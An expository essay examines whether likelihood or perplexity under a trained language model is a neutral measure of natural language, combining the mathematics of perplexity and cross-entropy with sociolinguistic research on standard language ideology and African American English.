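# Is likelihood under a trained model a neutral standard of natural language?

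## What a likelihood score measures and what it would mean for it to be neutral

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. From these probabilities, one can calculate the probability of a whole sentence or article. Chatbots write by repeatedly choosing a probable next word. Researchers and engineers also use the probabilities to judge text written by a person or another program. They compute how probable the text is under a trained model and treat a high probability as a sign that the text is natural, fluent or good.

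People write the same language differently depending on where they grew up, whom they are writing to and when they are writing. Whether likelihood is a neutral measure of naturalness across these differences depends first on what the score represents.

### Tokens, likelihood and perplexity

Language models work with tokens, which the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. The usual way to choose a set of tokens is byte-pair encoding, which their chapter *Words and Tokens* (2025) explains. The algorithm starts from single characters, joins the pair that most often appears side by side in a large body of text (a corpus) into one unit, and repeats this step tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens, and rarer ones stay in pieces. Spelling can change the number of tokens, as in an example from *The Dialect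 Tax* (Yang, 2026), where "building" may be one token and "buildin'" three.

A model gets its probabilities from pretraining. It predicts each next token in an enormous amount of web text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Later training teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Naturalness scores usually come from a base model.

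For a text of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The likelihood of the text is the product of these:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The product shrinks as the text grows, which makes long and short texts hard to compare. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens gives an average. In practice "likelihood" usually means this average log-probability per token. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Reversing the sign gives the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is also the loss that pretraining drives down, and perplexity (PPL) is its exponential:

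$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{\log P(w_1,\dots,w_T)}{T},\qquad \text{PPL}=e^{\text{NLL}}$$

Lower perplexity means that the model predicted the text better. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25, which gives it a perplexity of about 4.5. If a writer replaces the third token with one whose probability is 0.05, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 8.

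| Token | Probability | Log-probability (nats) | Probability after the swap | Log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Average | | −1.50 | | −2.07 |
| Perplexity | | 4.47 | | 7.95 |

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a perplexity of *k* corresponds to an even choice among *k* options. Swapping one word has therefore raised this text from about four and a half options per token to about eight. The swap lowers the text's total log-likelihood by 2.3 nats. Spread over four tokens, that is 0.58 nats each; over a hundred tokens it would be 0.023, and perplexity would rise by only about 2 per cent. A single unusual form therefore has a large effect on the perplexity of short texts such as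 tweets.

*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) reports a median of 3.43 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 31, for a sample of real texts under GPT-2, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. The artificial texts that the paper's method generated under the stricter of two privacy settings had a median of 5.28 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 196.

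Average and total negative log-likelihood can rank two versions of a message differently. A version with 12 tokens averaging 2.0 nats each has a total of 24 nats, while one with 10 tokens averaging 2.2 nats each has a total of 22. The shorter version is therefore more probable, even though its perplexity is higher. Since tokenizers split some spellings into more pieces than others, comparisons between two ways of writing the same message can depend on which figure a researcher reports.

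### A text and a model together

Perplexity began as a way to evaluate language models. Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM first used the term for them, according to Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *N-gram Language Models* (2026). To compare models, one computes each model's perplexity on the same test text and prefers the model with the lowest, treating a high perplexity as a fault in the model. The chapter gives an example with three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On a test set from the same newspaper, the model that uses no context has a perplexity of 962, the one that uses the previous word has 170, and the one that uses the previous two words has 109.

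When researchers use perplexity to score texts rather than to evaluate models, they hold the model fixed and count a high perplexity against the text. But a high perplexity means only that the text and the model fit each other badly, and the formula cannot show whether the problem lies in the text or the model.

A toy language from the same chapter has three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the test text is "red red red red blue". The text has a perplexity of 3 under a model that gives each colour a probability of one third, and 1.89 under a model trained on mostly red text, which gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. If red and blue are swapped to make "blue blue blue blue red", the perplexity is still 3 under the first model but rises to 6.6 under the second. The swapped text is as orderly as the original, but it scores three and a half times worse under the second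 model because that model was trained on mostly red text.

The same is true of real English. Jurafsky and Martin compare models trained on Shakespeare with models trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, find no overlap between the sentences they generate, and conclude that a model trained on one corpus is of little use for predicting text as different as the other. They also discuss dialect, quoting a tweet in African American English whose author writes that a phone "finna die". "Finna" is an auxiliary verb that marks the immediate future. A model trained on text where the word is rare will give it a low probability, much as it would a typing error, and the score does not distinguish the two.

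### Reading the score as naturalness

Researchers do treat the score as a measure of naturalness, some of them explicitly. In *Are These Even Words?*, De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025) studied speech generators that can produce clear, high-quality audio of meaningless syllables. They detected these with perplexity, which they say can quantify "how natural a sequence of tokens appears under the model". Their results give this reading some support. Ten people transcribed 125 clips that several systems had generated from silent video of speakers, and the researchers compared the errors in those transcripts with various automatic scores. The errors had a correlation of 0.59 with GPT-2 perplexity, computed on the output of a fairly weak speech recogniser, and 0.01 with a widely used predictor of audio quality. Likelihood can therefore help distinguish language from meaningless syllables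 where other measures fail. But the experiments did not compare speakers of different dialects, and a score that did well in all of them could still rank two perfectly good sentences by how common their forms were in the training text.

Other authors move from likelihood to naturalness more quickly. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) explains lower GPT-2 perplexity as greater probability under a standard language model, then uses "i.e." to restate this as "more fluent and syntactically natural". Minneker (2026) teaches in the course slides *N-gram Language Models* that a higher probability means a more "likely" or "natural" sequence.

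Some papers describe perplexity more carefully. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), low perplexity means that a text is typical under one model's learned distribution, and this wording affects how we interpret the paper's results. Three AI systems rewrote people's personal narratives, and all three lowered the GPT-2 perplexity, GPT-5.4 the most, from 22.8 to 17.7. If perplexity measured naturalness, the rewritten stories would be more natural than the stories as people told them. It is much easier to believe that the rewriting made them more typical of the text GPT-2 predicts well. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) calls perplexity a "weak proxy" for fluency, and *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) collects objections to using it alone, since repetitive text can score well and punctuation and length can shift the score. These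 objections apply to perplexity as a measure of anyone's fluency, and whose fluency it measures is a separate question.

Researchers report likelihood when they evaluate generated text. Builders of training corpora use it to filter web pages, keeping those with low perplexity under some reference model. Some detectors of AI-written text instead treat low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its output, trainers often penalise the model for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, and they can also penalise improbable text directly.

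### Varieties of a language

A model's training text is a sample of what linguists call a variety, which is any form of a language with its own regular patterns. A variety may be as broad as English or as narrow as one politician's speeches. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2025) treats a variety as a population of texts, including conversations, defined by the people who produce them, the situation and the period. A dialect is a variety used by people of a certain social background, such as a region, class or ethnic group, while a register is a variety used in a certain kind of situation, such as news, chat or instructions. The two are independent, since people of any background may write both a text message and a letter to a court.

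A standard variety is a dialect like any other, except that schools, publishers and the state treat it as correct. Yang points out that this preference gives speakers of the standard variety better economic chances. Language ideology is the set of shared and often unspoken beliefs about which ways of speaking are better or clearer. The study of it covers how people come to see one dialect as the plain form of the language and the others as departures from it.

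The American case has the most research on language models and the most confusing labels. African American English (AAE) covers the forms of English that millions of people use in African American communities. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about". Some authors call it African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or African American Language (AAL). Experiments usually compare it with Standard American English (SAE), also called Mainstream American English or White Mainstream English. The labels differ in emphasis, but in this research they refer to roughly the same two varieties.

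Grieve and colleagues argue that every language model is a model of some variety of language, even when nobody knows which. Any corpus represents at least the smallest variety that includes all its texts, though it may represent it badly. For example, a handful of British emails and conversations is a sample of British English, even if a poor one. Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, adds that this is true even when a model's builder claims no interest in any particular variety. So every likelihood score has a reference population, the speakers, writers and texts whose language sets what is normal, whether or not anyone has named it.

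### Three things "neutral" could mean

A likelihood score is neutral in one sense if it is accurate about a stated population, meaning that the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which that population produces texts. Information theory gives a way to test this. Let *p* be the population's true distribution and *m* the model. The average loss of *m* on texts from *p*, called the cross-entropy *H(p, m)*, is never lower than the entropy *H(p)*, which measures how unpredictable the texts are in themselves. The two are equal only when *m* matches *p* exactly. One can therefore see which of two models is closer to *p* by comparing their average losses on fresh texts from the population. Nobody knows the entropy of a real language, so this test ranks models without showing how far the best one is from *p*. The population must also be named, because a model may be accurate about American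 newspapers but poor on American English. Grieve and colleagues trace many problems in language modelling to a mismatch of this kind, between the variety a model is meant for and the one its corpus represents.

**Even-handed between varieties.** A score is neutral in this sense if the same message scores equally well in either variety. Researchers test this by scoring pairs of texts that express the same message in different forms and averaging the gap in nats per token. Yang applies this kind of test to tokenizers, checking whether measures such as the number of tokens are similar when the content is the same.

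One might think that accuracy rules out even-handedness, because an accurate model of a population in which few texts are in AAE has to give AAE a low probability. The arithmetic supports only a weak version of this. Let AAE texts be a share $\pi$ of the population, and let $p_{\text{AAE}}$ be the true distribution of AAE texts alone. An accurate model *m* of the whole population gives any AAE text *x* a probability of at least $\pi\,p_{\text{AAE}}(x)$, so that

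$$-\log m(x)\;\le\;-\log p_{\text{AAE}}(x)+\log\frac{1}{\pi}$$

With a share of 5 per cent, the last term is about 3 nats. It is added only once per text, because an accurate model predicts the rest as AAE after a few tokens have revealed the variety. Over a hundred tokens it adds at most 0.03 nats per token, though over a fifteen-token tweet it could add 0.2. It may also be added more than once if the writer moves between varieties within a text. Rarity alone cannot produce a gap of half a nat per token over a hundred tokens, which is 50 nats in total. Either the model has learned AAE poorly, or the AAE texts are less predictable in themselves, for instance because their spelling varies more. In the second case, even a perfectly accurate model would not be even-handed.

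A neutral score could be one that is **free of any value choice**, meaning that nobody had to decide whose language counts or for what purpose. No likelihood score is neutral in this sense, because someone chose the corpus the model was trained on. Even someone who aims to represent American English fairly has to decide how much weight each dialect gets. Grieve and colleagues want a corpus to reflect both the size and the distinctiveness of each dialect, but these can call for different weights. Weights based on the number of speakers also differ from weights based on the number of published words.

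Choosing to measure likelihood doesn't seem to make the score partisan, just as deciding to count people doesn't make a census partisan. Every measurement begins with such a choice, and anyone who runs the same model on the same text gets the same perplexity. But deleting a web page or marking down an essay because its perplexity is high treats typical language as better language, and data on how often language occurs doesn't support that judgment.

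## How linguists explain why one variety comes to seem neutral

People treated typical language as better language long before anyone trained a model on it. Linguistic anthropologists have studied this habit since the 1970s, under the names linguistic ideology and language ideology. Michael Silverstein, whose 1979 essay started the field, used the term for beliefs that speakers state when they explain or justify how their language works. Shirley Heath had used it two years earlier for ideas that a group finds self-evident and so has little reason to state. Irvine (2022), in *Revisiting Theory and Method in Language Ideology Research*, points out that this difference affects method. Researchers who follow Silverstein's definition should listen to what people say about language, but that may be the wrong place to look for the ideas Heath described.

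Irvine tries to use the word "ideology" without implying falsehood. She calls an ideology partial because it leaves something out and because it belongs to somebody with a stake in the matter. A belief about language can therefore be ideological and still be correct, though incomplete. This fits likelihood fairly well, since nobody disputes that perplexity accurately reflects a model's probabilities, only what people leave out when they read it as a measure of naturalness.

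James and Lesley Milroy, in *Authority in Language* (1985), described standardisation as the suppression of optional variation. Where speakers have two ways of saying something, schools, dictionaries and editors settle on one and treat the other as a mistake. No community ever finishes this process, so the Milroys regarded the standard as more an idea about a language than a variety anyone speaks. Rosina Lippi-Green, in *English with an Accent* (1997), defined standard language ideology as a bias towards an idealised, uniform spoken language that powerful institutions impose. They name writing as its model, but it comes mostly from the speech of the upper middle class.

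Suppressing options also makes text easier to predict. Suppose half of a population's writers spell a word one way and the rest another. Even a perfect model of that population loses 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2) on the spelling the first time the word appears in a text. If schools and editors get everyone to use one spelling, that loss falls to zero. A standard variety can thus score better under a fully accurate model merely because people have made it uniform. In *Versteasch du mi?*, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) take a historical version of this point from the linguist Britta Schneider, who argues that nobody could have built language models without the large, uniform body of text that standard languages and mass schooling produced.

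### How a way of speaking comes to stand for a kind of person

In 2000 Judith Irvine and Susan Gal described three processes by which people turn differences in speech into differences between kinds of people. They called these processes iconization, fractal recursivity and erasure. Irvine's later article illustrates them with online comments about accents in Maryland, which lies on the old border between the American North and South.

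In iconization, people treat a feature of speech that merely points to a group as if it depicted the group's character. When Irvine was 17, she left Maryland for an elite university in Massachusetts, where her new acquaintances told her, with some amusement, that she sounded southern. She thought they meant that she was stupid. As she understood it, they reasoned that southern speech is slow and that slow speech comes from a slow mind. Irvine has no evidence that she spoke more slowly than they did, but she changed the way she talked. She and Gal later renamed the process rhematization, to stress that people suppose the resemblance whether or not it exists.

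In fractal recursivity, as Gal describes it, an observer applies the "same" distinction repeatedly, so that each category divides the way the larger one did. The Maryland commenters took the contrast between South and North that divides the United States and used it to sort the counties of their own state. Gal and Irvine's *Signs of Difference* (2019) has a case from Senegal, where people contrast nobles with griots, a caste of praise-singers, and then find the same contrast between branches of one lineage and between whole ethnic groups. Someone who divides American English into correct English and dialect can likewise then divide AAE into a more and a less proper kind.

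Erasure leaves out the people and forms that do not fit the scheme. The Senegalese account leaves out the descendants of slaves. The commenters who mapped Maryland's accents by county said almost nothing about race. A Wikipedia entry on the Baltimore accent, first written by sociolinguistics students, describes Black and white working-class speech but omits the middle and upper classes. Irvine concludes that experts do ideological work too. Erasure can also happen in language technology. Catalogues sort language data by standard three-letter codes, and Platzgummer and colleagues note that a variety without a code is practically invisible to developers. About 300,000 people use South Tyrolean German as their main everyday language, but developers mostly count it under a broader heading and seldom test how well their systems handle it.

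One of the Maryland commenters, from Montgomery County near Washington, said that some people heard a southern accent in their speech and others a neutral one. Another commenter described that county's speech as "generic American/no accent". Everyone has an accent, so this description needs explaining.

### Authority from somewhere and authority from nowhere

The linguistic anthropologist Kathryn Woolard comes close to explaining how a standard begins to seem neutral. In *Language and Identity Choice in Catalonia* (2005), she says a language has authority when listeners respect and accept the word of the people who speak it. She finds two sources of this authority in modern Western societies, authenticity and anonymity.

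A variety has authority from authenticity when people value it because it belongs to a particular people and place. Listeners care about what it reveals about the speaker, sometimes more than about what the speaker is saying. The sociolinguist Ghjacumu Thiers interviewed a Corsican who rejected a proposed standard for the language because he could not place it in any region. He called it "a nowhere Corsican." Woolard puts AAE in the same class because people value it for its roots in particular neighbourhoods. Such roots help minority varieties survive, but they also have drawbacks. Woolard told Gershon (2017), in *Kit Woolard on her new book, Singular and Plural*, that people come to think such a language suitable only for expressing its own community's views, and that they suspect outsiders who use it of taking what isn't theirs. People might well suspect a chatbot that answers in AAE of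 the same thing.

The dominant language, by contrast, draws authority from anonymity, because it seems to belong to nobody in particular and so equally to everyone. Listeners attend to what the speaker means and treat the language itself as transparent. Woolard calls this a "voice from nowhere", after the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase for objectivity, "the view from nowhere". Because anyone good enough and clever enough could supposedly have learned the language, failing to learn it looks like the speaker's own fault.

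People have to create the impression that a variety is neutral. In nineteenth-century Hungary, according to Gal, many of the linguists and activists who made the modern standard were not native speakers of Hungarian. They claimed that their standard came from no region or class and followed only from the inherent laws of the language. Joshua Fishman argued in the 1960s that immigrants to the United States had adopted English so widely because Americans did not think of it as any ethnic group's language, so learning it did not seem to mean betraying one's own people.

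The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called a language with this kind of official acceptance the legitimate language, and thought its authority rests on a mistake he named misrecognition. Listeners recognise the authority of the dominant language but fail to see the history and the differences in power that produced it. Schools cause much of this misrecognition by teaching the speech of particular groups as though it were simply the language. Woolard compares this to money laundering, in which capital from a particular source passes through a respectable institution and afterwards nobody can see where it came from. The process works less well on people at the margins. Woolard writes that young Black Americans overwhelmingly shun the English of the school as "Too White".

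A language can also fail to seem neutral across a whole region. Catalans heard Spanish as the language of a particular place, above all under Franco's dictatorship. In 1985 the linguist Ángel López García proposed instead that Spanish began as a common language among speakers of Basque and Romance, with origins "everywhere and nowhere" and no native speakers who owned it more than others. Woolard leaves the accuracy of this history to others and treats it as a founding myth for a modern, multilingual Spain. Later advocates of Spanish as a world language used the same idea to make Catalan, Galician and Basque look narrow and backward beside a language that supposedly belonged to nobody. Yet much of the commercial value these advocates claimed for Spanish came from Latinos in the United States, who keep the language as an authentic sign of who they are.

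When people read likelihood as naturalness, they give the score an anonymous authority. The text that sets the norm came from millions of writers, and training pools their writing without keeping track of who they were. The formula for perplexity contains no reference to any group, so an engineer can say that the result follows from mathematics alone, much as the Hungarian reformers appealed to the laws of the language. The comparison with laundering is limited, though, because a model's builders can publish what went into its corpus, and readers can then check whose language it was. Pooling many writers may also produce a fair sample of a population if someone has chosen the proportions carefully. Anonymity explains why people don't think to ask about the sample, but it doesn't show that the sample is bad.

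### The grammar of a stigmatised variety

People who hear the standard as plain English are likely to hear other varieties as English with mistakes in it. The best-known reply comes from the linguist William Labov, who studied the speech of boys' street groups in Harlem from 1965 to 1968. In *The Logic of Nonstandard English* (1969), he attacked the view, common among schoolteachers at the time, that nonstandard English is illogical and that children who learn standard forms are also learning to think.

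Labov was arguing against particular opponents, including the psychologist Carl Bereiter, who had proposed to teach Black four-year-olds "as if the children had no language at all". In *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence*, a 1972 *Atlantic* article that also criticized these opponents, Labov reports that when a teacher in Bereiter's preschool asked where the squirrel was, a child who answered "In the tree" had to say "The squirrel is in the tree" instead. Most speakers of standard English would also give the shorter answer.

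African American English (AAE) has rules that a speaker can break. One is that an unchanging "be" marks habitual action, so "She be working" means that she usually works or keeps working, not that she is working at the moment. Janice Jackson tested this with children, using pictures from *Sesame Street* in which Elmo eats cookies while Cookie Monster lies ill in bed without any. When she asked who "is" eating cookies, the children chose Elmo. When she asked who "be" eating cookies, the Black children who spoke AAE tended to choose Cookie Monster, who eats them habitually, while white children still chose Elmo.

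AAE speakers can also leave out "is" and "are" when these verbs link a subject to a description, a use that linguists call the copula. Labov (1969), in *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, found that AAE speakers can drop the verb only where SAE speakers can shorten it. SAE speakers can shorten "she is nice" to "she's nice", so AAE speakers can say "she nice". SAE speakers can't shorten the "is" in "I don't know where she is", so AAE speakers keep it.

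| Sentence | Do AAE speakers use it? | Meaning or reason |
|---|---|---|
| She working | Yes | She is working now |
| She be working | Yes | She usually works or keeps working |
| I don't know where she is | Yes | The verb has to stay |
| I don't know where she | No | SAE speakers cannot shorten "is" here either |

An editor who corrects "she be working" to "she is working" changes the sentence's meaning. SAE speakers need an adverb such as "usually" to express what AAE speakers express with the verb alone.

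Labov's most famous example is about reasoning. Larry, a fifteen-year-old member of a group called the Jets, told an interviewer that your spirit goes to hell whether you are good or bad. Labov set out his argument in standard English. Everyone has a different idea of God, so nobody really knows that God exists. If there is a heaven, God made it, and a God who doesn't exist can't have made one. So there is no heaven, and you can't go to a place that doesn't exist. The argument has a gap, since it moves from nobody's knowing that God exists to God's not existing, and Larry never explains why hell should survive when heaven does not. But the gap is still there in Labov's standard English version, so Larry's dialect did not cause it. (Labov himself says that Larry is playing a game with ideas and isn't committed to any of them.)

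One such speaker is enough to refute the claim that nobody can argue in AAE. Labov went further and wrote that working-class speakers are in many ways better reasoners and debaters than middle-class speakers, who lose their point among qualifications. He supported this with contrasting examples but, as he acknowledged, no systematic counts. The case for AAE as a full language does not depend on this comparison.

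He also showed that a test's setting can affect how able a child seems. Leon, who was eight, answered "Nope" to nearly every question from Clarence Robins, a skilled Black interviewer who had grown up in Harlem. Robins came back with potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat down on the floor and brought up taboo subjects. The two boys then had so much to say that they kept interrupting each other. Leon's answers in the first interview reflected a poor match between him and the situation, just as high perplexity reflects a poor match between a text and a model. In both cases it is easy to attribute the whole mismatch to the speaker.

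In *Objectivity and commitment in linguistic science*, Labov recalls violent disputes among linguists about the structure and origin of the dialect during the first decade of this research. By 1979, when Black families took the schools of Ann Arbor, Michigan, to court, linguists agreed enough to testify that the children's English was a distinct and regular variety. The judge ordered the school board to help teachers recognise it and take it into account when they taught reading.

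### What the listener adds

Jonathan Rosa and Nelson Flores argue in *Unsettling race and language* (2017) that listeners who take white speech as the norm hear deficiency in the speech of racialised people, even when those people use forms that would pass as standard from anyone else. On this view, the judgement begins with the listener's idea of the speaker, so changing the speech may not change the judgement. Rosa and Flores therefore doubt the remedy that a purely grammatical account would suggest for low opinions of AAE, which is to teach people that AAE has rules and teach its speakers the standard as well.

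A 1992 experiment by Donald Rubin gives the idea some support. He played students a lecture recorded by a native speaker of American English, showing some a photograph of a white woman and others a photograph of an Asian woman. The students who saw the Asian woman remembered less of the lecture, although the recording was the same. The form of speech also matters. For a 1999 study with Thomas Purnell and William Idsardi, John Baugh telephoned landlords around San Francisco in three dialects he had spoken since childhood. In mostly white areas, he got fewer appointments to view a flat when he used AAE or Chicano English than when he used SAE.

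When a model scores a text without any context, two people who type the same sentence get the same perplexity, whatever they look like. In this respect, the score is fairer than Rubin's students were. But a text's probability depends on what comes before it, so adding a description of the writer before the text can change the score. Listeners of the kind that Rosa and Flores describe also play a part before and after the scoring. They were among the editors and publishers who decided which writing would reach print and later enter a corpus, and they are among the people who see a perplexity of 80 and conclude that the writer has poor English.

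### How the idea reached language technology

Researchers in language technology had published on "bias" for some years before many of them took up this scholarship. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Su Lin Blodgett, Solon Barocas and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language processing. They found that the reasons given for the work were often vague or inconsistent, and that many papers did not explain what harm a system did, to whom, or why it counted as harm. They urged other researchers to start from the relation between language and social hierarchy, including language ideologies, and used the treatment of AAE as their main example.

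Their demand applies to likelihood too. If an AAE message scores half a nat per token worse than its SAE counterpart, that is a fact about a model. Anyone who calls the gap a bias needs to explain what happens to the writer as a result. A filter might delete the writer's page, or a grader might lower their grade. Without such a consequence, the gap could simply reflect that the model was trained on newspapers and is used to study newspapers.

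Genevieve Smith, Eve Fleisig and colleagues (2024) brought the older term into the discussion of chatbots in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*. They argue that AI-generated text, by using SAE as the default, strengthens the belief that SAE is the most appropriate English. Their position paper classifies the open problems and does not measure whether readers' beliefs change. We can easily observe that chatbots write mostly standard English, but we need separate evidence of how this affects what people think of other varieties.

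Platzgummer and colleagues are cautious about how models will affect variation within a language. They trace the authority of standard languages to the same two sources as Woolard, anonymity and authenticity, and they expect models to extend the dominance of English and a few other standard languages. But more people accept a standard as the best form than use it, and if other forms are more frequent in what people write, models may reinforce those instead. A schoolteacher may mark "gonna" wrong however many people write it, while a model trained on enough informal text will give it a fairly high probability. Prestige affects that probability only through its effect on which texts people wrote, published and kept.

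### The uses of a shared standard

John Honey, in *Language is Power* (1997), defended standard English against the linguists. He argued that it gives people access to higher education, public debate and most of what has been written in English, and that those who tell poor children their own dialect is just as good are keeping them from these things. Much of this is right, and Labov does not deny it. He wrote in the *Atlantic* that linguists think everyone has a right to learn the standard. They reject the idea that a school must turn its pupils into copies of white suburban children before it can teach them anything else.

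Woolard's fieldwork provides a better argument for anonymity than Honey's. When Catalonia regained its autonomy after Franco, speaking Catalan meant presenting oneself as an authentic Catalan. Many young people from Spanish-speaking families avoided the language because they could not claim that identity, or felt that claiming it would betray their own. Woolard argued that Catalan could succeed as a public language only if its tie to ethnic identity loosened. In the late 1980s she watched a class in a working-class Barcelona school reject their teacher's view that speaking Catalan expressed who one was. The students planned to use Catalan at university, where they expected it to be the ordinary language. A language that seems to belong to no particular group can thus be open to newcomers. But this openness was uneven, because the young people who took up Catalan in public life in those years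 came from the middle class or above.

These are good reasons to teach a standard, but they don't make it more natural than other varieties. People need a shared variety to be widely known, and another variety would serve if schools had taught it as widely. Similarly, driving on the left in Britain saves many lives because everyone does it, not because the left is the natural side of the road. Someone who wants to know whether a letter will look right to a bank has good reason to measure how closely it follows standard written English, and can call this a measure of standardness rather than naturalness.

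### Whether a model can have an ideology

It may seem odd to apply the concept of ideology to a base model, which is a large set of numbers. It has no opinion about which English is better, just as a count of surnames is not prejudiced against the rare ones. This objection holds under Silverstein's definition, which requires speakers who put their beliefs into words to justify their language. It also holds under Heath's, which includes unspoken assumptions, because those too belong to a group of people.

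But people still choose the training text and decide to read the resulting perplexity as a measure of naturalness. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) argue that nobody can build a corpus without adopting some language ideology. Irvine now prefers to speak of "ideological work", meaning what people do with assumptions about language in pursuit of their own projects. On that usage, an engineer who deletes a page because its perplexity is high is doing ideological work, and the question of what the model believes hardly arises.

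A model trained on people's words may also pick up some of their attitudes. If it had learned only how often forms occur, it would just give "she be working" a low probability. If it had also learned the kind of association that Irvine encountered in Massachusetts, it would connect the form with the speaker's character. Researchers can test for this by giving a model the same message in AAE and in SAE and comparing how probable it makes words such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as descriptions of the speaker. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues ran such a test in 2024 and found that the models they studied connected the AAE versions with more negative words. A model can reproduce that association without believing anything, but an employer who used it to sort job applicants would still be acting on the association.

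## Why a probable text is not the same as a natural one

A model may absorb people's attitudes from its training text, but its training objective contains no preference for one dialect over another. Defenders of likelihood can support this with the theorem that log loss, the negative log-probability of what happened, is a proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

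Suppose that at a certain point in a text 70 per cent of a population's writers put "going to" and the other 30 per cent put "gonna". A model that gives "going to" a probability of *q* has an expected loss of

$$-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

This is 0.61 nats when *q* is 0.7, 0.69 when *q* is 0.5, and 0.76 when *q* is 0.9, so the model does best by matching the population.

Other plausible rules don't have this property. If engineers rewarded a model with the plain probability it had given to the word that appeared, the expected reward would be 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* is 1, so training would produce a model that never predicted "gonna". Log loss prevents this, because a model that rules out the minority form incurs an infinite loss as soon as one writer uses it.

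If a model has enough capacity and is trained successfully on enough text from a population, its probabilities approach the frequencies with which that population produces texts. An ideal model is therefore neutral in the sense that it is accurate about a stated population.

The 0.7 is the share of this population that writes "going to", and log loss works just as well with any other share. In a second population, where only 20 per cent write "going to", the best *q* is 0.2. If someone pools the two, with nine texts from the first for every one from the second, the best *q* is 0.65. Each of the three models exactly matches the texts it was fitted to, yet the second gives "gonna" the higher probability and the other two give it to "going to". The theorem doesn't determine which model should be used to judge anyone's writing.

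### What the model gets wrong and what nobody could predict

The average loss of a model *m* on texts from a population *p* has two parts. One can separate them by writing log *m*(*x*) as log *p*(*x*) minus log(*p*(*x*)/*m*(*x*)) and averaging each piece:

$$H(p,m)=\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)}+\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}}_{\text{divergence } D(p\,\|\,m)}$$

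The first part of a model's expected loss is the entropy of the text, which even a perfect model incurs. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that maximising likelihood amounts to minimising the divergence, since training cannot change the entropy. They use *p* for the distribution of texts in the training corpus, which may differ from that of the language as a whole.

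Only the divergence is the model's failing. Let *A* stand for AAE and *S* for SAE. The gap in average loss between them is

$$H(p_A,m)-H(p_S,m)=\big[H(p_A)-H(p_S)\big]+\big[D(p_A\,\|\,m)-D(p_S\,\|\,m)\big]$$

Suppose a model's average loss is 3.4 nats per token on African American English (AAE) and 2.9 on Standard American English (SAE). If the true entropy of AAE is 3.1 nats per token and that of SAE is 2.8, then 0.3 of the 0.5-nat gap comes from the difference in entropy, and the other 0.2 comes from the model fitting AAE less well. If both varieties have an entropy of 2.7, the whole gap comes from the model's poorer fit to AAE. The perplexities are the same in both cases, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to the model.

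These entropies are unknown, but researchers can find a lower limit for the part of the general model's loss that comes from its divergence from the variety. They can train a second model only on text from that variety and compare the two models' losses on new texts. The second model's loss cannot be lower than the entropy, so if the general model's loss is higher, the whole difference must be due to divergence. For example, if the second model's loss is 3.0 nats and the general model's is 3.4, divergence accounts for at least 0.4 nats of the general model's loss.

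### How much rarity can cost

An ideal learner penalizes a document only once for being in a rare language variety, and an exact formula shows that this penalty grows slowly as the variety gets rarer.

Let a share *w* of the documents in a corpus be in the variety *A*, with distribution $p_A$, and let $p_B$ be the distribution of all the others. An ideal model of the corpus gives a document *x* the probability

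$$m(x)=w\,p_A(x)+(1-w)\,p_B(x)$$

Such a model in effect keeps a running estimate of whether the document is in *A*. The estimate starts at *w* and rises whenever a word appears that is commoner in *A* than elsewhere. By Bayes' rule, its value at the end of the document is $\alpha(x)=w\,p_A(x)/m(x)$. Solving for *m*(*x*) and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log m(x)=-\log p_A(x)+\log\frac{\alpha(x)}{w}$$

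The first term on the right is the loss of a perfect specialist in the variety. The second is the extra loss from starting with the wrong prior, which never exceeds log(1/*w*) because $\alpha(x)$ is at most 1.

Let *w* be 0.007 per cent, a low estimate of AAE's share of the documents in a training corpus. Suppose some of a document's words are each 100 times as common in AAE as elsewhere, and the rest are equally common in both.

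| Distinctive words so far | Estimated probability that the document is in AAE | Extra loss so far (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 41% | 8.7 |
| 3 | 98.6% | 9.6 |

After three such words, the model predicts the rest of the document almost as well as a specialist would. The total extra loss stays below about 9.6 nats no matter how many more follow, which is 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens. Yang measured a gap of about 0.56 nats per token, or 112 nats over the same length. Rarity alone could explain a gap that large only if fewer than one document in 10<sup>48</sup> were in AAE.

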